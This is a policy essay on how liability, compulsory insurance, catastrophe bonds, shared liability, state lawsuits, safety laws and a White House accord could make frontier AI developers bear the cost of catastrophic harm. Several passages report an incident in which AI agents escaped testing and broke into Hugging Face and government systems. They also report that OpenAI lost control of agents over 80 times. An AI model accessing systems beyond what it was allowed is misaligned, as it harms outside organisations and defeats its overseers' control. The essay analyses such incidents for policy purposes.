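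Liability may have improved Character.AI's behaviour while the company still had something to lose. In 2025, after the first lawsuits, it banned teenagers from talking to its chatbots, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. But once a company is insolvent, another claim costs its owners nothing. Safety rules are easier to enforce against a bankrupt company. Bankruptcy generally halts private lawsuits and the collection of money, but a state can still ask a court to order the company to stop breaking the law, according to the National Law Review.

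The families may also have a richer defendant in Google, and the bankruptcy does not automatically end claims against it. Google argued that it was a separate company and that a 14-year-old boy's death happened before its 2024 deal, but a judge found enough grounds for the claim to continue. However, no partner would have enough money to pay for a $5 trillion disaster.

### Paying for the danger in advance

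Several remedies would increase the money available to cover a developer's liability. The table applies them to the $800 billion developer, assuming prices reflect the risk exactly. It counts only what the developer would have to pay, and the row on shared liability assumes three developers of equal value.

| Remedy | Who pays besides the developer | What halving the risk is worth to the developer |
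|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Nobody | $4 billion |
| Compulsory insurance of $200 billion | Insurer | $5 billion |
| Fully insured liability, capped at $200 billion | Insurer | $1 billion |
| Shared residual liability | The two rivals | $4 billion, plus $4 billion to each rival |
| Catastrophe bond of $50 billion | Investors | $4.25 billion |

Society would gain $25 billion, so none of them closes the gap.

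Under compulsory insurance, a developer can't operate without a policy. If the chance of a $200 billion loss is 1% a year, covering it would cost about $2 billion a year plus the insurer's expenses. If the developer halves the risk and the insurer can tell, the premium falls by about $1 billion. The developer saves that money every year, whether or not a disaster would have happened. So even a manager who plans to leave in three years, and might ignore a distant lawsuit, has a reason to reduce the risk.

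The premium also depends on the insurer's opinion of the danger, not the developer's. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects the most successful developers to be the ones that most underestimate the risks, an example of the winner's curse. Insurers tend to do the opposite and charge extra when they are uncertain. In this respect, a premium resembles the tax at release that Guerreiro and colleagues considered, except that a company with its own money at stake estimates the risk.

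But insurance can also make people less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Take a smaller accident that would cost $200 billion and has a 1% chance of happening. An uninsured developer could pay for it, so halving the risk would be worth $1 billion to the developer. If an insurer covers the whole loss but can't tell careful developers from careless ones, it charges them the same premium, and a developer gains nothing by halving the risk. In a 2005 article, Shavell found that compulsory insurance works well when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but may backfire when they can't.

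### When insurers reduce harm

Insurers have a mixed record of reducing harm. Some have audited their customers, enforced safety codes, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter regulation. Others have underpriced policies to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses cases of both kinds to work out when insurance reduces harm overall. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

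Trout's answer depends first on how badly companies behave without insurance. If customers and courts already make a company careful, insurance can add little, and moral hazard may outweigh that benefit. He therefore sees less potential in insuring against faulty products than against catastrophes that hurt people who aren't customers. This fits Tsoy's model, in which travel agencies had their own commercial reasons to make their chatbots safer.

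Insurers must then be able and willing to reduce the danger. Frontier AI makes this hard because insurers have no records of past catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. They would have to study how a disaster could happen and estimate how likely each step is, as nuclear insurers do. Trout also expects insurers to monitor developers closely, since they would have so little other information.

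Insurers are not moving toward covering catastrophic AI risks on their own. Ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, and in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These exclusions protect insurers from a risk they can't price, but they also remove insurers' financial reason to inspect the developer.

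Trout proposes a narrow mandate that would require a few major developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a single specialised insurer. He thinks a broad mandate that covered routine accidents would be worse. He would also forbid pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. A developer that paid premiums to its own captive would only be moving money between its own accounts.

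A single insurer could insist on costly precautions because no competitor could undercut it. It would also benefit from funding safety research that helps every developer, whereas competing insurers would each hope that another paid for it. A monopoly might overcharge, so Trout's earlier paper suggests regulating the premiums or setting up a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. A mutual has less reason to overcharge, but the developers that own it might agree to hold one another to weak safety standards.

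Insurers, like developers, can be judgment-proof. An insurer with $50 billion that sells $200 billion of cover couldn't pay in full if all of it were claimed. It can charge too little, collect premiums for years and go bankrupt if the disaster comes. An insurance mandate therefore also needs a rule on how much capital the insurer must hold.

The developer's own $800 billion would leave $4.2 trillion of the $5 trillion uncovered. Insuring that at a 1% risk would cost $42 billion a year, more than Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. A company that can't afford the premium shouldn't run the risk if the 1% estimate is right and its revenue reflects most of the good it does, but both assumptions are in doubt.

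If the law requires developers to have insurance before training or release, an insurer can also stop a project by refusing to cover it, whereas a lawsuit can't stop one. The insurer would then work partly like a licensing agency. Unlike damages, the requirement could restrain a developer that is racing, because its domestic rivals would have to meet it too.

### What nuclear power can teach

American nuclear power has the best-known scheme of this kind. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, an operator must buy about $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $160 million per reactor. Together, these two sources of money come to about $16 billion. The industry is not liable for anything above that, and Congress would decide whether to compensate the remaining victims.

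Trout's 2024 paper proposes a similar arrangement for AI. A developer would be strictly liable for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only against the developer and not, for example, against a company that built a product on its model. Exclusive liability reduces legal costs and lets insurers put all their capacity behind one policy, but it also removes a reason for companies that build on the model to be careful with it.

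Inspection is the strongest part of the precedent. American Nuclear Insurers, the nuclear industry's only liability insurer, sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and gives their recommendations to the operators. A separate mutual insurer requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an inspection body that Askell and colleagues consider an example of successful self-regulation. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and two of the utility's top executives lost their jobs.

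It is hard to tell how much insurance has contributed to nuclear safety, because a federal regulator was inspecting the same plants. The shared pool that forms the upper layer has never had to pay, because claims from even the worst American nuclear power accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, stayed well within the first layer. The Fukushima accident in Japan cost well over $100 billion, several times the American limit.

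The liability cap is the most doubtful part to copy. Trout argues that it need not make developers less careful, because bankruptcy already limits what they pay. He wants the cap set well above what they could pay without insurance, but doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make them more careful. These two positions now conflict for the largest AI startups, because a $200 billion cap could protect a company like Anthropic, valued at $965 billion, from claims it might otherwise have to pay.

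With the cap, halving the risk would be worth $1 billion to the $800 billion developer, instead of $4 billion. The developer could still lose its customers after a disaster, but the cap would leave it with less to lose overall. To meet Trout's own condition, the cap would have to rise with the value of the companies.

He also warns that a higher cap would mainly lead developers to do less, since the largest risks may be hard to lower by spending more on safety. He sees this as a drawback because AI could bring large benefits that developers don't capture. Anyone who thinks frontier development is moving too fast, as Amodei does, would instead have a reason to favour the higher cap.

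### Making rivals pay

Under Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability, if one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to pay the rest. He takes the idea from state guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover the customers of an insurer that fails. The second layer of nuclear liability coverage works in much the same way.

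Suppose there are three developers, each worth $800 billion, and one causes $1 trillion of harm. That developer pays $800 billion and its rivals pay $100 billion each, so the victims recover everything, at least in theory. If the harm is $5 trillion, all three go bankrupt and the victims get at most $2.4 trillion.

The scheme does little to change what the first developer would do alone. That developer would lose $800 billion in a catastrophe with or without the scheme, so halving its own risk is still worth $4 billion to it. But under the scheme, halving that risk is also worth $4 billion to each of its two rivals. If the measure costs $10 billion, that is more than it is worth to the first developer but less than the $12 billion it is worth to all three, so the rivals have a reason to help pay for it or to press the developer to buy it.

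Friedman expects developers who share liability to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and to share alignment tools. A company that develops such a tool now gains little when others copy it, but under shared liability it would gain whenever a rival became safer. The developers might also form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done for their own liability, and offer better coverage to members that take more precautions.

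Having to pay part of any large judgment could also give rivals bad incentives. They would have a reason to help the first developer win in court, and they might keep quiet about a danger they discovered in its models if publicity would make a claim easier to prove.

Friedman would make riskier companies pay a larger share of the bill, using a formula that might include computing power, the size of a company's models and its revenue from AI. But these factors measure a company's size better than its care. Two developers of the same size would owe the same amount even if one tested its models for six months and the other for a week. A formula that included the findings of outside evaluators would reward care more directly.

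A developer might take more risks if its rivals will help pay for the harm. Friedman's main answer is to charge the rivals only after the responsible developer has run out of money, but he worries that this could destroy a company close to a safety breakthrough or let a less scrupulous one buy its assets. Alternatives include a fixed amount above which the rivals start to pay, with the responsible developer repaying them over time. In the $800 billion example, with a threshold of $300 billion and no repayment, halving the risk would be worth $1.5 billion to the developer, plus its share of the savings on later contributions, instead of $4 billion.

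Friedman acknowledges that the scheme depends on ordinary liability law. If courts rarely hold the first developer liable, its rivals have little to fear. The scheme also adds little if a catastrophe destroys the value of every developer, as in Gan's model. It is most useful for a disaster that the whole industry could pay for but a single company could not.

### Selling the risk to investors

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass part of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. The investors put money into a separate account for a few years and receive interest. If a specified disaster happens, the money pays for the damage. Otherwise, the investors get it back. An AI developer could issue similar bonds to compensate the victims of an accident.

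Suppose a safe investment pays 4% a year. A bond with a 1% annual chance of losing everything would have to pay about 5.05% to give investors the same average return, and more if they dislike risk. If the developer halved that chance, the rate would fall to about 4.52%. On a $50 billion bond, the developer would save around $250 million a year in interest.

The money raised by selling a bond would be available when victims needed it, because neither the developer nor its creditors could spend it first. If Character.AI had sold a bond that covered harm to its users, the families would not have had to wait for the sale of the company. A bond can also pay out when an agreed event occurs, such as an attack that shuts down a power grid for a set time, without years of litigation.

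Investors will accept low interest on a catastrophe bond if the model is safe, but also if the bond covers only an unlikely event. A developer that writes the definition can therefore raise money at a low rate by defining the event narrowly. A regulator could prevent this by setting standard definitions, but it would have to predict which kinds of disaster to include.

The existing market for catastrophe bonds is also too small, at tens of billions of dollars, or around 1% of the $5 trillion in the example. Investors like these bonds partly because a hurricane in Florida hardly affects the rest of their savings. A disaster that cost $5 trillion would probably bring down share prices too, so investors would lose money on their bonds and their shares at the same time. They would demand much higher interest for that risk, if they accepted it at all.

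### Harm that no market can cover

Insurance works best when a few customers have accidents while the others keep paying premiums. That may not be the case with AI developers, because a single failure could lead to many claims at once if several models share a flaw or thousands of companies use the same model.

Trout envisions a government backstop for risks that private insurers can't cover. The United States already has one for terrorism, under which the government shares insurers' losses after a large attack. With a backstop for AI, taxpayers would pay for the worst disasters. The backstop would give developers no reason to be careful unless the government charged more for it when the risk was greater. To do that, the government would have to make the same difficult estimates as an insurer.

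Even without an official guarantee, expecting a government rescue could weaken a developer's incentive to reduce risk. Trout's 2025 paper calls this effect "charity hazard." If the $800 billion developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the government would save it after a disaster and leave its owners with their shares, halving the risk is worth $2 billion to it instead of $4 billion. A government could reduce the effect by promising that any rescue would wipe out the shareholders, but investors might doubt the promise if much of the economy depended on the company.

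None of these remedies works for human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. An insurer therefore has no financial reason to charge for that risk, and a bondholder has no reason to demand interest for it. Even a developer fully insured against every survivable disaster could pay nothing for the risk of extinction. Weil's punitive damages would add a charge for it, but only after a smaller accident and only up to what the developer and its insurer could pay.

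## What current law makes developers pay

A developer's assets and insurance help victims only after a court finds that the developer owes them money. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents. Most claims therefore depend on state tort law that is much older than AI.

Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to shut down a hospital's computers. Because doctors can't see a patient's records, they give her the wrong drug, which leaves her disabled. Her medical bills and lost wages come to $2 million, and a jury would value her pain and suffering at $3 million. She has never used the model, and the criminal has no money, so she sues the developer in California.

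### From duty to damages

The patient must first show that the developer owed her a duty of care. California makes everyone responsible for injuries that result from a lack of "ordinary care or skill", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post, probably won't protect the developer. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) says the statute covers only users' speech, not content that a company's own model helps produce.

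People who lose only money have a weaker claim. A gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost income. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not sue the gas company for negligence to recover that income, because the leak had not injured anyone in the businesses or damaged their property. A pharmacy that lost customers while the hospital was closed would face the same obstacle.

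In a negligence claim, the patient would also need to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, such as a filter that blocks requests for help attacking hospitals. The developer holds most of the evidence, including its test results and usage logs, so she would need court orders to get it and paid experts to interpret it.

Taking the same precautions as its rivals isn't a complete defence for the developer. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though few tugs carried them. The ruling weakens Weil's argument that negligence requires only well-established practices. It helps plaintiffs less when nobody has yet invented a precaution that works.

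The patient could claim instead that the model was a defective product. Product liability is often strict, but it is narrower than the strict liability Weil wants, because she would have to prove a defect, often by showing that a safer design was feasible. California has let bystanders sue over defective products since 1969, so it wouldn't matter there that she had never used the model.

Courts have long doubted that software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed where they concerned the design of its app, but not where they concerned the ideas its chatbots expressed. The ruling came early in the case, and no appeals court reviewed it before the family that sued agreed to settle. Schonander and MacCarthy note that courts have also begun to apply product liability rules to addictive designs in social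 media.

Product law fits the break-in at Hugging Face less well, because OpenAI had never supplied the model mainly responsible to anyone outside the company. Hugging Face could claim negligence or sue under the laws against hacking. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a victim with at least $5,000 in losses to sue, but it generally covers only intentional access, and OpenAI did not tell its agents to break in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September that such laws may be hard to apply because legislators wrote them with human intentions in mind, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

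To prove causation, the patient must show that the criminal used this model and that the attack would have failed without it. The developer can reply that the criminal would have used another model if this one had refused. This reply becomes stronger as more capable models become available for anyone to download.

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule, in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, AB 316 does not create strict liability. As an example of a similar defence, the commentary cites Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that its chatbot was a separate legal entity and lost.

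AB 316 therefore mostly confirms what courts would probably have decided anyway. A developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model did, which is close to the defence the law bars. That argument is harder to make if the company has published tests of its model's hacking abilities.

In the patient's case, the developer's best defence may be that someone else committed the crime. A court can decide that a third party's crime was too unusual for the developer to foresee, in which case the developer owes nothing. If the claim goes ahead, the jury divides the blame. Under a California ballot measure of 1986, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering, but the patient can collect all her medical bills and lost wages from any of them.

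If the jury assigns the developer 20% of the blame, the developer owes the full $2 million for bills and wages plus 20% of the $3 million, or $2.6 million in total. The patient never receives the other $2.4 million, because the criminal can't pay. In a state where defendants owe only their own share of all damages, the developer would owe $1 million.

Contracts can shift some costs to the developer's customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can't stop an outsider from suing the developer, but it may help the developer recover the cost from the customer. In Tsoy's model, this shift would hardly affect safety, because fees would adjust. But the model assumes that everyone can pay, and a small business could not pay a $50 million claim.

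### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

A state can sue even if no victim wants to. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. His first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Those systems included Australian government websites, where the agents allegedly reached non-public data.

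The second claim is public nuisance, which concerns harm to a community or a large number of people. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that the social value of unsafe testing is too small to justify the danger it creates for companies, public bodies and people online. If the court agrees, it could make OpenAI reduce a danger before anyone is injured, which the patient's lawsuit could not do.

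Bonta wants a court order requiring OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to return money or property it acquired through unfair competition and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits may be hard to identify because a test that goes wrong earns nothing directly, so the state would have to link the misconduct to later sales.

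California is also asking for a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and the complaint allows 100 more to be added. The statute does not define a violation, so the judge must decide how to count them. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe at most $400,000 together. If the judge instead counted one violation for each of one million people who had read a misleading statement, the maximum would be $5 billion.

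Courts have counted large numbers of violations in earlier cases. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The judge counted about 275,000 misleading communications under two consumer laws and set a penalty of $1,250 for each. An appeals court reduced the total to $302 million. Penalties like these go to state and local government, so they could make OpenAI more careful but would not compensate Hugging Face.

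The Los Angeles Times reported that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. He also points out that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A developer's public warnings can help a plaintiff show that the developer knew of the danger.

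OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the break-in (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If the tugboat ruling is a guide, OpenAI won't be excused just because other developers have the same problem. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

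At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. They accuse it of harming children, giving dangerous medical advice and coaching people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida's case, filed on 1 June, has ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Families and adult users had brought seven private suits in California the previous November, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025).

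Most of these cases concern users, but Florida's complaint also refers to conversations linked to a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, according to State AG Report. The state seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable for what its attorney general calls "reckless and willful conduct". Limited liability doesn't protect executives from claims over their own wrongdoing. If Florida wins on this point, the founders of other AI companies will face a greater risk of personal liability.

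### Safety laws without compensation

California and New York have laws aimed specifically at catastrophic risks from frontier models. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law applies only if the computing power used for training also cost more than $100 million, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

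California and New York both require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. To count as catastrophic in California, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. New York's threshold is 100 people killed or seriously injured. Neither state requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

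Victims can't sue under either law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the duties each law places on developers, and penalties don't go to people the model has harmed. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July, follows the same pattern and, according to Legal Examiner, gives people harmed by AI no way to claim compensation. It will require annual audits from 2028, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a safety measure costs $20 million, a developer would spend less by paying a $1 million fine.

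These laws may still help victims indirectly. If a developer promised in its plan to test for hacking abilities and then skipped the tests, the injured patient could use the broken promise as evidence of negligence. But this gives developers a reason to promise as little as the law allows.

### Bills that would raise or lower the bill

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI as a product. It would let people sue developers in federal court over a defective design, a missing warning, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product. The bill's definition of a claimant covers any person, so the patient would not need to be a customer. The bill would apply regardless of the size of the company, the model or the harm.

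It would also make some claims easier to prove. A plaintiff could use circumstantial evidence to show that a system was defective if the injury is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, according to a summary on Mondaq. A company that deploys someone else's model would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed or intentionally misused the model. Otherwise it could usually be dismissed from the case, as long as the original developer was solvent and subject to the court's jurisdiction.

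The AI LEAD Act would void contract terms that waive a person's rights or unreasonably limit liability, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Plaintiffs would have four years to sue. The bill would also cover harm that happened before it became law, which could lead to a constitutional challenge. It was still in the Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* (2025).

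Hawley's newer bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, applies only to hacking. He previewed it in September 2026 and announced it with the Democrat Chris Murphy on 1 October. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that his first outline would have made companies liable for designing agents recklessly. The announced version goes further. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

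This would remove the problem of intent in cases like Hugging Face's. Murphy also says that company heads could go to prison. Prison could deter the executives of a company that has too little money to pay for the harm it risks, since the company's bankruptcy wouldn't shorten their sentences. It could also make them too cautious, especially if nobody can predict which safeguards a court will find reasonable.

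Senate leaders, including the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were discussing a different proposal in September. Companies would have a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and the commerce secretary could demand proof and send in auditors, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The government would check compliance before harm occurs, and the duty might make developers more careful without requiring them to compensate victims. The proposal would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules.

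On 7 October two Democrats published plans of their own. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which addresses harm by AI agents, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senator Maria Cantwell's framework concentrates on federal safety standards, continuous testing and audits before release (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*), but it also calls for legal accountability for foreseeable harms (IANS, *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*). The Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress and are preparing bills on testing and company liability for January (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*). Trump could still veto them.

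Illinois considered a bill, SB 3444, that would have freed developers from liability for "critical harms", which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* defines as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million in computing power to train. According to Cutinello, it was an initiative of OpenAI.

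To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model and publish a transparency report at release. It would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for AI or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

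The bill's main advantage is that it would give developers a strong reason to keep their published promises. For the $800 billion company with a 1% chance of a disaster, avoiding liability would be worth up to $8 billion. But each developer would write its own protocol. The bill requires the protocol to cover certain subjects, including tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, but does not set how strict any of them must be.

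The threshold could also discourage developers from containing a disaster. If a careless developer's model caused $900 million in property damage, victims could sue as usual, but at $1.1 billion they could recover nothing. A developer that used an emergency measure to keep the damage just below $1 billion could therefore owe almost $1 billion, which it would have avoided by letting the disaster grow. The Illinois Senate returned the bill to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, when the bill's committee deadline expired, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

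The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill that does almost the reverse. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without requiring victims to prove a defect. A company that released a model for anyone to download would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from it, including harm from versions others had modified. That would deal with the criminal's role in the patient's case, if the harm was large enough to count as catastrophic. Neither approach can make a developer pay more than it has, so the model bill would still need the insurance Trout proposes.

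A federal law could also replace some of the state rules. A House package drafted by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would block for three years state laws on how companies build AI models, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). It would leave general consumer protection laws in place, so a suit like California's under its Unfair Competition Law could probably continue. None of the 11 bills in the package had reached the House floor by mid-September.

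### What changes in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI, as a product, while American courts are still debating whether software counts as one. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that go on sale or into service after that date.

Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it was careful. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Anyone injured can claim, including a bystander. If the developer is outside Europe, the victim can claim against the importer or the developer's European representative. People in Europe may therefore have an easier claim against an American developer than people in countries without such a rule.

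The directive helps with the two hardest parts of the patient's case. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or its causal role once the victim shows that it is likely, though the developer may rebut the presumption. If a defect and a criminal both contributed to an injury, the criminal's part does not reduce what the developer owes the victim.

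Under the directive, countries can also no longer cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at €70 million or more, as the old rules allowed. But developers can still usually avoid paying if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, though countries can exclude this defence. That leaves much of the gap that worries Weil, since some of the most serious risks come from behaviour that nobody yet knows how to detect.

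The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data not used exclusively for work. It doesn't cover lost income on its own, invasions of privacy or discrimination. Businesses can't claim under it, so a European company in Hugging Face's position would have to prove fault under national law. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made that easier by giving victims access to evidence and letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

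### Which harms reach the developer's accounts

The table assumes that the victim can identify the developer and that the developer can pay.

| Harm | United States | European Union, for new products |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's unsafe design leads to a user's injury | Possible through negligence or product liability, with settlements but little appellate law | Yes, if the user shows a defect |
| A criminal uses a model to injure a stranger | Uncertain, because the developer can blame the criminal | Yes, if weak safeguards make the model defective |
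| Agents escape from a test and break into a company | Possible through negligence, but no court has decided | Only under national law |
| A business loses sales but suffers no damage | Usually no | Not under the directive |
| A model creates a danger but harms nobody | No compensation, though a state may seek penalties or an order | No compensation |

These differences can determine whether a developer buys even the $20 million safety measure. Suppose that half of the $10 billion loss to outsiders consists of injuries and damaged property, and the other half of lost sales that nobody can recover. If the injured people and property owners recover 20% of their losses, the developer pays them $1 billion and loses $500 million of its own, for a total of $1.5 billion. Cutting the chance of an accident by one percentage point is then worth $15 million to the developer, which is less than the measure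 costs. It would buy the measure only if they recovered more than 30%.

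## Whether companies can bind one another

Companies can also make promises to one another without waiting for a court or a legislature. On 29 September 2026, executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's now-preferred term for artificial intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

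### Four layers and no penalty

Each signatory promised four layers of controls and audits. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and makes sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator also assesses it. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and sees that someone fixes the problems.

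A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", but the signatories agreed only that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time, as IANS reports. The auditor reports to the board, and nobody has to publish the findings, so a rival might learn nothing from them. The accord also doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race.

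The accord specifies neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, as Business Standard points out, so the audits could vary widely. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who is qualified to audit a developer or what makes an auditor independent. A company could ask the firm that helped design its controls to judge them, or leave its riskiest work out of the audit, and still claim to have kept its promise. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these questions open. California has begun to address them with new laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

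The signatories took two months to set dates. On 3 December they met administration officials and agreed to form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each aims to have its board committee meet by then. An auditor who starts on 31 December might therefore have no standards to audit against for a month. Because the standards will be internal, each company could also set its own.

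Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than this without any agreement. When Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Amodei says one way he encourages such imitation is by asking recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But rivals have less reason to copy a practice that slows them down. For example, Anthropic carried on training when OpenAI paused some of its own in August.

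### Why a safety pact can look like a cartel

Companies that want more than imitation need an agreement, and antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal per se and refuse to hear any justification. If the only three bakers in a town agree to bake less bread, they can't defend the agreement by arguing that people were eating too much bread.

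A joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could put it in the same category as the bakers' agreement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that safety might not justify a pause even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

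Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, where the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people who took no part in any sale. But a company's lawyers must advise it before any court has decided, and winning antitrust plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. State attorneys general can also sue when federal officials choose not to.

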